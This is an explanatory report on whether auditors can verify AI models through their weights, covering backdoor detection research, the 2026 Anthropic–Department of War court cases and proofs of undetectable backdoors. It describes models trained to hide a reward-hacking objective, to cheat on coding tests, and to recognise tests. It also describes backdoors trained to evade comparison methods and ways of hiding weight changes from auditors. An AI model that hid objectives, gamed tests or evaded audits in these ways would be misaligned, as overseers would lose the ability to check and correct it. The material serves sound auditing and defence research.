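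Both birthplaces are correct, so that difference was harmless, but other differences affect accuracy. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) gave mathematics problems to a seven-billion-weight model that reasons at length before it answers. They switched off random sampling and varied only the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size. With 16-bit arithmetic, accuracy varied by up to 9% and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation almost disappeared.

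Long answers make the problem worse, because one changed word can lead the model into a different line of reasoning. The detector handles each photograph in a single pass, so it has fewer chances to diverge. Even so, engines compiled from one image model disagreed on up to about 0.8% of predictions in the tests on embedded boards.

Disagreements like these add to the contractor's limit on failures, just as conversion errors did in the runway example. With a limit of 0.1% from the tests and 0.8% disagreement from rounding, the contractor can promise only a failure rate of at most 0.9%, since in the worst case every disagreement turns a right answer into a wrong one. The contractor can avoid the problem by running the 3,000 tests on the aircraft's own hardware and software.

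### Readable source code never proved behaviour either

Reading a program's source code has never proved how the program will behave, so it may seem unfair to criticise a weights file on these grounds. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, was in public source code for two years before anyone reported it. Thompson showed in his lecture that clean source code can produce a compromised program. Mathematicians have also proved that no general procedure can determine from the code of every possible program whether it will ever do a particular thing. The 1992 audit procedure was therefore right to pair document review with functional tests.

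Code review nevertheless gives an auditor evidence about untested inputs. Suppose the water pump has two pressure sensors, each with 65,536 possible readings. Together they have about 4.3 billion combinations, far too many to try by hand. But a reviewer who sees that the program uses each reading only to compare it with 8 bar can work out how it handles every combination.

The same review could find a planted trigger, such as a rule that keeps the valve open when the sensors read exactly 3.127 and 9.904 bar. The 3,000 random tests would almost certainly miss that combination, but the program has to contain those numbers or code that computes them. A skilled programmer could disguise the rule, but the reviewer can ask what each line is for and insist that the contractor remove any line without a good explanation. In a neural network, the same rule could be spread over thousands of weights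 that also serve other purposes. Researchers can detect some backdoors from the weights, but nobody can find one by reading the file as a reviewer reads a program.

Testers can also use source code to choose what to test. A tester who sees the figure 8 in the pump program will try 7.9, 8.0 and 8.1 bar. For the most critical programs, DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, requires tests that exercise every decision in the code, and engineers must trace the code back to a written requirement. A neural network also has something like decisions, since each *relu* unit is either at zero or active. But a layer with 4,096 such units has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible combinations of these states, and none of them corresponds to a requirement such as "shut the valve at 8 bar".

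The difference is also clear after a repair. A programmer who corrects the valve rule changes a few lines, and a reviewer can see that the rest of the program is the same. An engineer who corrects a model by training it further may change every weight slightly. The auditor can compute the size of each change but can't tell from the sizes how the changes affect the model's behaviour.

This comparison overstates the advantage of source code in one respect, because customers buy a lot of software without seeing the code. Even then, the supplier has a readable description of the program, and a customer with enough bargaining power can ask an independent laboratory to review it. The supplier of a large neural network has no such description.

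### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 two federal courts considered how much it matters that a deployed model stays the same. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024, and the Department of War had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The department demanded a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and on 3 March the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, formally designated the company a supply chain risk.

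The department's technical case came from a four-page memorandum in which Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of an operation. He also warned that the department would be operating a "black box" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors. Hashing would reveal an alteration to the deployed weights, but not a backdoor that was in them from the start.

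Hegseth relied on two separate statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, and the company had to challenge them in different courts:

| | District court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the court took the law to cover | Covert sabotage or subversion | Control of a product that could deny its function, whatever the motive |
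| Result | Set the designation aside | Upheld the designation, 2 to 1 |

### A model that the supplier cannot reach

In the district court, neither side disputed that a deployed Claude model is static. Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down once it is in a national security system. The company cannot patch a model like ordinary software, so it has to train a complete replacement. Before deployment, the department and its cloud providers test each new model with prompts that imitate real work, and Anthropic neither performs nor supervises the tests. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model.

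The government's argument changed during the case. On 17 March, Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions, and the government's lawyers then described the threat as "model poisoning". Judge Rita Lin answered that the department controls when it deploys a new model, and that the government had offered no evidence that its existing tests would miss a vulnerability planted by Anthropic.

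Lin set the designation aside mainly for legal reasons. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing. She also found that openly insisting on contract terms was not the covert sabotage the statute addresses. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

Lin's technical findings depend on what the parties chose to contest. Much of the evidence that deployed models are static came from a declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, which the government did not rebut. An auditor could check this directly by hashing the deployed files at intervals. The government did not show that its tests were inadequate, but that does not mean they would find a backdoor. A backdoor with a one-in-a-billion trigger would pass 3,000 tests whether Anthropic, one of its rivals or an intruder had planted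 it. This is a sound reason to worry about black boxes in general, not just Anthropic's models. Lin similarly noted that many defence IT suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update without detection.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended the government's position for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group. He argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. However, the court record shows that Anthropic could enforce its two restrictions only by contract, not by technical means, and could not see the department's prompts.

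### A supplier that trains the next version

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 act. The news site Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes in detail the opinion, which Judge Gregory Katsas wrote and Judge Neomi Rao joined. Anthropic had told the court that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

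The majority's decision depended on the meaning of "manipulate", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis from a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case. The majority took the word to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, with or without a bad motive, so it did not matter that Anthropic's intentions might be good. On that reading, any supplier that trains a model to refuse certain requests could count as manipulating it.

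The majority also had a practical concern, that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could cause military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). At the May hearing, Katsas had worried that the model was still unpredictable, and Rao had called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

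Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She pointed out that "manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" in the statute, and concluded that it covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that, under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. She did not address the free speech question, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The majority did, and found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy.

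The two courts' accounts of the technology are compatible, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute. A model can stay exactly the same while the department runs it, even as the supplier decides how its successor will behave. The successor has different bytes, so last year's tests do not apply to it, and a match between the fielded files and last year's baseline is no evidence of how it will behave. The majority was right that a static model does not resolve the issue for a customer who needs new versions.

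But the department can also test the new version, and testing would address some of the majority's concerns better than others. If a model refuses one in every 100 ordinary tasks, a random sample of 300 such tasks has a 95% chance of revealing at least one refusal. The department could therefore find an overly constrained model before relying on it. Its tests might miss a refusal that occurs only in rare battlefield conditions, and a planted trigger would be much harder to find.

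In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. The agency was using the commercial version, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with its partners to resolve the problem. A digest would have distinguished the two versions, which share a name, but only tests on the agency's own work could have shown that the commercial version would refuse some of it.

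Neither ruling is likely to be the last. An appeal against Lin's earlier injunction reached the Ninth Circuit in April. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear its case, arguing that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because the court had reversed several earlier rulings that favoured the executive.

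### New models within 30 days

The Department of War intends to update its models often. Its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, which Hegseth issued on 9 January 2026, calls for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. The same document requires the "any lawful use" term that Anthropic refused.

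Thirty days is ample time to check digests and signatures. The tests take longer, especially if people have to judge the answers. At one minute per answer, 3,000 trials take 50 hours, which two people could finish in less than a week. If the department wants to limit the failure rate to one in a million, it needs about three million trials without a failure. Judging them would take 50,000 hours, or more than 200 people working eight hours a day for all 30 days.

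Software can grade some answers, for example by checking whether the model named the right vehicle or refused a task. The department can also run the old and new versions on the same prompts and have people examine only the answers that differ in substance. This would show where the new model has changed but would miss any fault that both versions share. If the tests are not finished after 30 days, the department can keep running the previous version, because it already has that version's digest and test results.

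## What inspection of weights has revealed so far

A backdoor that 3,000 tests would miss is still in the weights, so an auditor who could interpret the weights could find it without the trigger. Nobody can yet fully interpret a large model, so researchers look for partial signs, usually in models where someone has planted a behaviour for them to find. Their success depends on the model's size and on what they have to work with, such as an earlier version of the model.

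### Why single weights are hard to interpret

Suppose part of the detector has to keep track of trucks, snow and camouflage nets, but has only two intermediate values, *h₁* and *h₂*, to store them in. Training might settle on this arrangement:

| In the photograph | *h₁* | *h₂* |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | 1 | 0 |
| Snow | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Net | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The next layer can still recognise snow by computing:

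*snow = relu(−0.5h₁ + 0.87h₂)*

If the photograph contains only snow, the result is about 1. If it contains only a truck or only a net, the sum is about −0.5, which *relu* turns into zero. If a truck and snow appear together, their values add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and the result drops to about 0.5. The arrangement therefore works best when the three things rarely appear together.

All three affect *h₁*, so an engineer looking at one weight that multiplies *h₁* can't tell which of them it is for. The rule for snow also needs two weights here, and in a real model it might need thousands. Researchers call this packing superposition. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes the underlying hypothesis that an ordinary network approximates a much larger one with few connections, which would be easier to follow.

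### Sorting clean models from backdoored ones

A computer might detect a backdoored model even if nobody understands the model's weights. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, tested this in its TrojAI programme, which began in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. In each round, evaluators trained a collection of clean and backdoored models. Research teams built detectors using labelled examples, and the evaluators ran them on models the teams had not seen.

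A typical weight-based detector summarises each block of weights with a few numbers, such as the largest value, the average and the strength of its main patterns. An ordinary classifier then learns which summaries are typical of backdoored models and scores each new model.

Because the order of hidden units is arbitrary, one team sorted the weights in each block by size before comparing models. Sorting raised the AUC from 0.54, close to chance, to 0.87 for small digit-recognition networks trained from random starting weights. It lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80 for a group of image models fine-tuned from the same public model, because such models keep their units in the same order and sorting discards that information.

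Results varied widely between tasks. One team's detector reached 0.99 on models that recognise malware and 0.95 in a language round, but only 0.75 on object detection, which is also the aerial detector's task. Another method scored 0.96 in one object-detection round but 0.52 in a later one, where the best competing method reached 0.93.

Detectors with these scores can still have a serious problem with false alarms. If the scores of clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of clean models will catch about half of the backdoored ones if its AUC is 0.95, and about 9% if its AUC is 0.75. Reese and colleagues call false positives a persistent challenge. They occur partly because clean models can learn shortcuts that resemble backdoors, such as identifying cows by the grass around them.

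The teams did not know which of the hidden models had backdoors, but they had labelled examples from the same round, and their detectors often overfitted to those examples. In a round with large language models, four detectors had perfect scores on backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tested these detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the worst result was close to guessing. In an earlier round with question-answering models, weaker backdoors made little difference to detection.

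Weight-based detection also became less accurate as models grew, and TrojAI did not cover models with more than about seven billion weights. On larger models, the teams had more success with trigger inversion, which searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. That search is much harder for language models because the number of possible texts is enormous and a trigger can be an abstract topic. Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security problem.

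### Comparing a model with its previous version

A contractor with one new detector doesn't have hundreds of labelled clean and backdoored copies to train a classifier on. But a configuration audit always has a baseline, so when the contractor delivers an update, the auditor can subtract the old weights from the new ones and study only the difference. For a first delivery, the auditor could use the public model the contractor started from as the baseline, if the training record identifies it. The comparison won't find a fault that both versions share.

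The changes in the weights may form a pattern. Suppose an update adds these numbers to a block of four weights:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| Output 2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |

The update changes all four weights, but its only effect is to compute 0.1 × input 1 + 0.2 × input 2, then add twice the result to output 1 and the result itself to output 2. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition finds such patterns in blocks of any size and ranks them by strength.

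*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses this calculation to monitor language models. The method takes the 20 strongest patterns from each of two blocks per layer, or 1,280 in a 32-layer model. While the model runs, the software records how closely the model's internal activity normally matches each pattern. It then flags any text that produces a match outside the normal range.

One test of the monitor used five published models, with about seven billion weights each, that refuse harmful requests unless a secret trigger is present. The monitor flagged at least 98.7% of requests with the trigger and fewer than 2% of ordinary requests. A rival method that used only the models' answers caught between 0.3% and 32% of requests with the trigger and raised false alarms on 2% of requests.

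Zhong and Raghunathan report that the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of triggered requests by the end of the answer in all nine of their backdoor setups, with false alarms below 1%. However, their table includes a setup in which it flagged only 67%. They think this happened because the trigger words, including "2024" and "OpenAI", also occurred in the ordinary text used for comparison. The results were much better with different trigger words.

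The monitor works without advance knowledge of the trigger, but it can flag the trigger only when someone uses it. That makes it more useful for watching a model in service than for inspecting one before delivery. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried an open-ended audit of three public models with seven to eight billion weights. They ran a million conversations through the models and looked at the conversations that matched each pattern most and least closely. They found, among other things, that Qwen's training had emphasised emoji. In a follow-up test, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, compared with 26% and 6% for the other two models.

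Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compare activations, the intermediate values that a model computes as it runs. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the old and new models on the first few words of 10,000 unrelated web texts.
2. Subtract the old activations from the new ones and average the differences.
3. Translate the average difference into words that it makes the model more likely to produce.
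4. Add a multiple of the difference to the new model's activations while it answers ordinary questions, which exaggerates whatever the update taught it.

For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "Culinary", and a request for a joke produced text about a cake recipe. The researchers gave such results to an AI agent and asked it what the update had been for, without hinting at the topic. Across 33 altered models with 1 to 32 billion weights, the agent identified the update's broad purpose in 91% of cases. An agent that could only question the models did so in 39%, even with ten times as many questions. All 33 models had been altered, so the test did not measure false alarms.

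The method works because all the training examples in a narrow update have something in common, which leaves a constant trace in the model. Broad training in how to chat left little or no trace. Mixing unrelated text into the training examples also weakened the trace. When Minder and colleagues mixed the two in equal amounts, the agents' average grade never exceeded 2 out of 5, roughly the mark for naming the broad topic. A contractor's routine update would probably use varied data too, so an auditor should expect results below 91%.

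A comparison can also detect real but incidental changes and miss the main one. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a model that researchers had trained to assume its user was a woman. Two comparison methods missed this and instead detected a side effect of the training, shorter and less detailed answers.

### How a backdoor can evade a comparison

In November 2026, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin tested several comparison methods on the same backdoored models, each with four billion weights (*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*). The trigger "«DEPLOY-7»" made one of the models bring up whales. Each method ranked 72,558 words, and the researchers checked how high a whale-related word appeared.

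Researchers translated the differences between two models into words with a "lens", a calculation that estimates how a change inside a model affects its output. The basic version ignores the layers between the change and the output, while the newest, called the J++-lens, accounts for their average effect. The researchers also tested the method from *Diff Mining* (2026), which compares only the probabilities that the two models give to possible next words.

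Then they trained a second version of the backdoored model with a penalty for giving whale-related words any noticeable probability when the trigger was absent. These were the highest ranks of a whale-related word:

| What the method compares | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor trained to leave no trace |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, with the J++-lens | 1 | 1 |
| Weights, with the basic lens | 28 | 17 |
| Activations, with the J++-lens | 2 | 368 |
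| Activations, with the basic lens | 131 | 13,983 |
| Output probabilities | 1 | 8,582 |

The penalty prevented methods that run the models on ordinary text from detecting the backdoor, but comparing the weights still revealed it. Across all the backdoors, comparing weights with the J++-lens put a telltale word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

An attacker can also defeat the weight comparison by reordering the hidden units, which hides the real change among thousands of irrelevant ones. The reordering would be conspicuous, though, and the auditor could refuse the update until the contractor restored the original order. Alternatively, the attacker can train only the blocks that read from the model's main stream of data, because the method examines only the blocks that write to it. An auditor would find that harder to object to, since engineers often leave parts of a model unchanged for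 good reasons. None of the methods withstood both the penalty and these changes to the weights.

The rankings are more favourable than a real audit would produce, because the researchers chose the telltale words in advance. An auditor who didn't know about the whales would see "whale" at the top of a list, followed by "the", "for" and "s", and would have to decide whether that word mattered.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also checked for false alarms using control models, which they trained on the same prompts, including the triggers, but always with normal answers. The whale-related words did not rank high in the controls. But for a backdoor that switched off refusals, words such as "illegal" and "harmful" ranked as high in one control as in the backdoored model. A search for the trigger itself had the same problem, because the control had learned to recognise the trigger without acting on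 it. A few controls like these can provide examples of false alarms but not a reliable estimate of how often they occur.

### Audits with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition. It is a second neural network, which learns to rewrite each set of activations as a sum of a few "features" from a long list:

*activations ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …*

Each *v* is a fixed direction, and each *f* is the strength of that feature in the current text or image. For the two-value example above, a good autoencoder would learn three directions, one each for trucks, snow and nets. Researchers label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that the autoencoder won't have a feature for a backdoor if the trigger never appears in the autoencoder's training data.

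In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested such tools in an auditing game. They trained a language model to get high scores by exploiting flaws in reward models. Reward models are the programs that score a model's answers during training. The language model might, for instance, add chocolate to a recipe because it had learned that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

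The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and carefully designed prompts, so the game doesn't show how well they would have done with the weights alone. It also included no unaltered model, so it didn't test whether teams would raise false alarms. Anthropic has not published the model's size.

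In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the game many times. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests, in 56 versions of a model with 70 billion weights. The agent was told that each version had a planted behaviour but not which one.

The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by using another AI model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, without looking inside the target. Sparse autoencoders made little difference overall, although in one case they helped the agent discover a hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs instead of 1. Tools that examine or alter a model's internals helped most on the models that were easiest to audit, and made the agent slightly worse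 on average on the hardest ones.

Sometimes the autoencoder revealed a relevant feature, but the agent didn't follow it up. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing answers that fitted only the test cases. The autoencoder revealed a feature for the input and output formats of such problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

The agent ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. Wrong guesses therefore did not lower its score, though in a real audit someone would have to investigate them. One tool, which altered a model's activations to make it more honest, often caused models to confess to faults they did not have. The agent followed up these false leads instead of exploring further, which lowered its score, and it succeeded in only 22.3% of runs with this tool.

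Anthropic's 2025 system card, or safety report, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 used features to compare versions of this commercial model. Some of the features that grew most during the later stages of training responded to signs that a situation was artificial. When researchers suppressed such features, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. This suggests that test results depended partly on the model recognising that it was being tested.

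However, a feature that appears only in the new version may not represent anything new. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), training can shift the direction of an existing feature, and an autoencoder may then list it as a new one. The length of the feature list also affects the comparison. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an artificial test in which a difference between shared and exclusive features appeared with one choice of settings but not another. An auditor should therefore treat a new feature as a reason for more tests.

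*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports a better method of this kind. It found a feature that influenced the planted behaviour in all ten altered models examined, while older methods did so in four to six. The paper reports no false positives, but it uses that term for failures to find the planted behaviour, which most people would call misses.

### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition works on the weights themselves. It tries to write a network's weights as a sum of simpler components, each responsible for one operation. A block of four weights shows the idea:

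| | Original weights | Component A | Component B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 3, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, −1 |
| Bottom row | 1, 3 | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |

For the inputs 1 and 1, component A gives 4 and 4, and component B gives 0 and 0. For 1 and −1, A gives 0 and 0, and B gives 2 and −2. All four weights contribute to both operations, but each operation can be understood on its own once the components are separated.

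The method takes a trained network and a set of example data. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) explains how an earlier version, from *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), finds the components. For each example, the software estimates which components matter most, runs the network again with only those, and adjusts them until the output matches the original. It also keeps each component simple and makes the components add up to the original weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies a newer version to a language model.

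The method outputs a list of components for people to interpret, not a verdict on whether the model has a backdoor, so it has no false-alarm rate to compare with TrojAI's. Because the components add up to all the weights, any backdoor must be somewhere among them. But the method separates operations according to which components the example data require. If no example contains the trigger, the backdoor may be scattered across components that do other things.

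### Models trained to have few connections

Engineers can also train models so that their weights are easier to read. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each block to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

The researchers then chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they used software to remove as much of the network as possible without spoiling the result, leaving a set of connected parts called a circuit. On average, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

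The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. An early unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double marks. A later step finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. Keeping only the circuits preserved performance on the tasks, and deleting only the circuits severely damaged it.

The researchers found a flaw in a model by studying its circuit for closing lists of numbers, much as a reviewer finds a bug by reading source code. The model must write one closing bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. The circuit determines this by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers realised that a long list would dilute the average and make the model write too few closing brackets. The model failed this way when they tested it, and ordinary models of similar ability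 made the same mistake.

The researchers found that fault, which nobody had planted, by understanding the mechanism. But they had chosen the task in advance and picked the circuit because it looked simple. Each of the three circuits they studied by hand took about a day. They doubt that they could have traced the bracket circuit without examples of the task, because its parts have hundreds of other connections. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial share of the remaining weights one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models. This is a step towards reading weight-sparse models without choosing a task first.

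Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, both to train and to run, as an ordinary model of similar ability. They have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable ordinary ones. The extra computation might be acceptable for a small model that controls a valve, but probably not for the detector, which has to process 30 pictures a second on an aircraft's computer.

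## Whether weight inspection could become an audit test

An auditor who signs off a physical configuration audit (PCA) needs results that another auditor would also get. Comparing digests provides them, which makes it a useful standard for judging weight inspection:

| Requirement | Comparing digests | Inspecting weights |
|---|---|---|
| A claim written in advance | The manifest gives the expected digest | The contract would have to name the fault or the permitted change |
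| A procedure two teams can repeat | Any two teams get the same digest | Both teams would need the same tools, data and rule for deciding |
| Known rates of misses and false alarms | Practically zero for both | Someone would have to measure them on faulty and clean models |
| Coverage of the whole item | Every byte | Every weight, including those nobody can explain |
| Validity for the exact bytes | The digest identifies them | The inspectors would have to hash the file they examined |

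Current methods fall furthest short of this standard on repeatability and error rates. In tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, an AI agent with the best tool identified the planted behaviour in 58% of runs. If each run independently had that chance of success, two teams doing one run each would both succeed 34% of the time, and only one would succeed 49% of the time.

Measuring error rates takes many models. To show with 95% confidence that a method misses at most 5% of faults, an evaluator needs 59 models with planted faults, and the method has to find every one (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%). Testing 59 clean models without a false alarm would support the same limit on false alarms. For a limit of 1%, each group needs 299 models. The limits on missed faults apply only to faults like the planted ones, and an attacker can choose a different kind.

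### Three claims of rising difficulty

An auditor might want weight inspection to support any of three claims about the detector:

- a known fault is present, for example that a yellow square on a truck's roof makes the detector report a bus;
- an update changed only what the contractor intended, for example how well the detector recognises trucks in snow;
- the detector has no harmful behaviour.

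A known fault is the easiest to certify, because the auditor can confirm it by showing the detector a truck with a yellow square. A false lead wastes time but fails this test, so it never reaches the certificate. Certifying an update is harder because the auditor has to rule out every other change, though they can compare the model with its previous version. To certify that a model has no harmful behaviour, the auditor has to define "harmful" in advance and rule out such behaviour for every possible input, with no known-safe copy for comparison.

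### Backdoors that no efficient inspector can find

The strongest argument against certifying the absence of harmful behaviour is a proof in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022). It shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can give certain models a backdoor that no efficient inspector can detect, even with all the weights and the training data. "Efficient" here excludes inspectors whose computing time rises impractically fast as the model grows.

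The proof covers two simple kinds of model, both trained on top of randomly chosen features. For one kind, it assumes that certain lattice problems are hard, as many quantum-resistant signature methods do. For the other, a neural network with a single hidden layer, it assumes that computers cannot quickly find a group of points, all linked to one another, that someone has hidden in a random graph. A program that reliably detected these backdoors would also solve the problem assumed to be hard.

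A separate result in the same paper applies to any model, but only if inspectors can do no more than send it inputs and see the outputs. Assuming secure digital signatures, an inspector without the attacker's key cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model's output differs from the original's.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extend the theorem in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. They point out that in one of the 2022 constructions, someone without the key can produce stronger misleading inputs than the key's owner. Their own backdoor gives the trainer a large, provable advantage. For any input, the trainer can find a different one that the network treats as almost the same, and nobody else can efficiently find such a pair. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power would have little chance of telling the backdoored weights from weights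 without a backdoor.

This result covers networks with many layers under three conditions. The first layer must be random, fixed during training and much narrower than the input. The later layers must not magnify or shrink differences too much. The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. Photographs meet the condition on inputs, but detectors and language models normally have a trained first layer, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Other researchers extended the 2022 work to some language models in 2024. Bogdanov and colleagues describe that technique as far from practical, partly because even the honest models would have to contain deliberately scrambled circuits.

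An ordinary detector could therefore still be inspectable. But nobody has proved that it is, and a buyer can't assume that every supplier will choose a design the theorem doesn't cover.

### Replies to the theorem

One possible solution is for the buyer to control part of the training. In the 2022 constructions that withstand inspection of the weights, the attacker runs the prescribed training program on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the buyer could supply those numbers and require proof that the trainer used them. For the detector, the buyer could choose the random seed and check that it matches the one in the training record. This works if the supplier only provides computing power, but a supplier that also designs the training could hide something elsewhere.

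Another reply is that attackers cannot give the same protection to backdoors they plant through mislabelled examples, such as the trucks with yellow squares. Kaneko (2026) proved this in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. If training can learn the trigger rule from 300 labelled examples, an auditor with 300 similar examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant it this way.

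Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the text, the attacker and the auditor both became more successful as the number of examples grew. When the trigger depended on a fully random key, neither did better than guessing.

The auditor needs labelled examples of the trigger, though, and having the weights doesn't automatically provide them. The result would help an investigator after an attack, when there may be photographs of a convoy that the detector mislabelled. An auditor inspecting a new delivery normally has no such photographs. The proof also doesn't cover backdoors written directly into the weights.

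A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see. Suppose a model should multiply its input by 3, but a supplier has planted a wrong answer for the input 5. A small program avoids that input by picking a random number, say 12.4, and asking the model about 17.4 and 12.4. The answers are 52.2 and 37.2, and their difference is 15, the right answer for 5. The program repeats this with other random numbers and takes the median result, so a few wrong answers elsewhere do no harm.

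The method needs no access to the weights and does not assume the supplier is honest. It works only for tasks whose right answers lie close to a linear or polynomial formula, or to one of a class of yes-or-no rules that includes short decision trees. A model that converts a sensor reading into a flow rate might qualify. Nobody knows such a formula for recognising trucks, so the method offers no guarantee for the detector.

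### Explanations that change with the wording

Most methods for explaining a large model examine a simpler stand-in, such as a sparse autoencoder. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether the explanation stays the same when someone rewords the input. In one example, the original sentence activated features about growing a pathogen. After a minor rewording, the strongest features were about workplace culture, and an auditor who relied on them would have approved the request.

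They searched for the rewordings that changed the model's strongest features most, comparing the top 20 before and after each change. In the least stable layer of GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym left only about 8 or 9 of the 20 in place. The same kind of replacement left about 15 in Gemma 2, a newer model. When another language model rephrased the whole sentence, about 2 remained in GPT-2.

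Some of this instability comes from the model rather than the explanation, because GPT-2's own next-word prediction changed in 21% of the one-word tests. Either way, it is a problem for the auditor, because two teams that word the same request differently may get different explanations from identical weights.

### Nanda's doubts and Amodei's forecast

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the founders of interpretability research, argued in 2025 that it will not reliably find deception in highly advanced AI systems. He accepted that a deceptive model could fake its answers, which is a reason to inspect its internals. However, the inspection tools also miss things, and researchers have no complete, correct explanation of a model to check them against. A model may contain many untidy special rules alongside the mechanisms that researchers can describe, and it might learn to compute in ways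 that their tools don't reveal.

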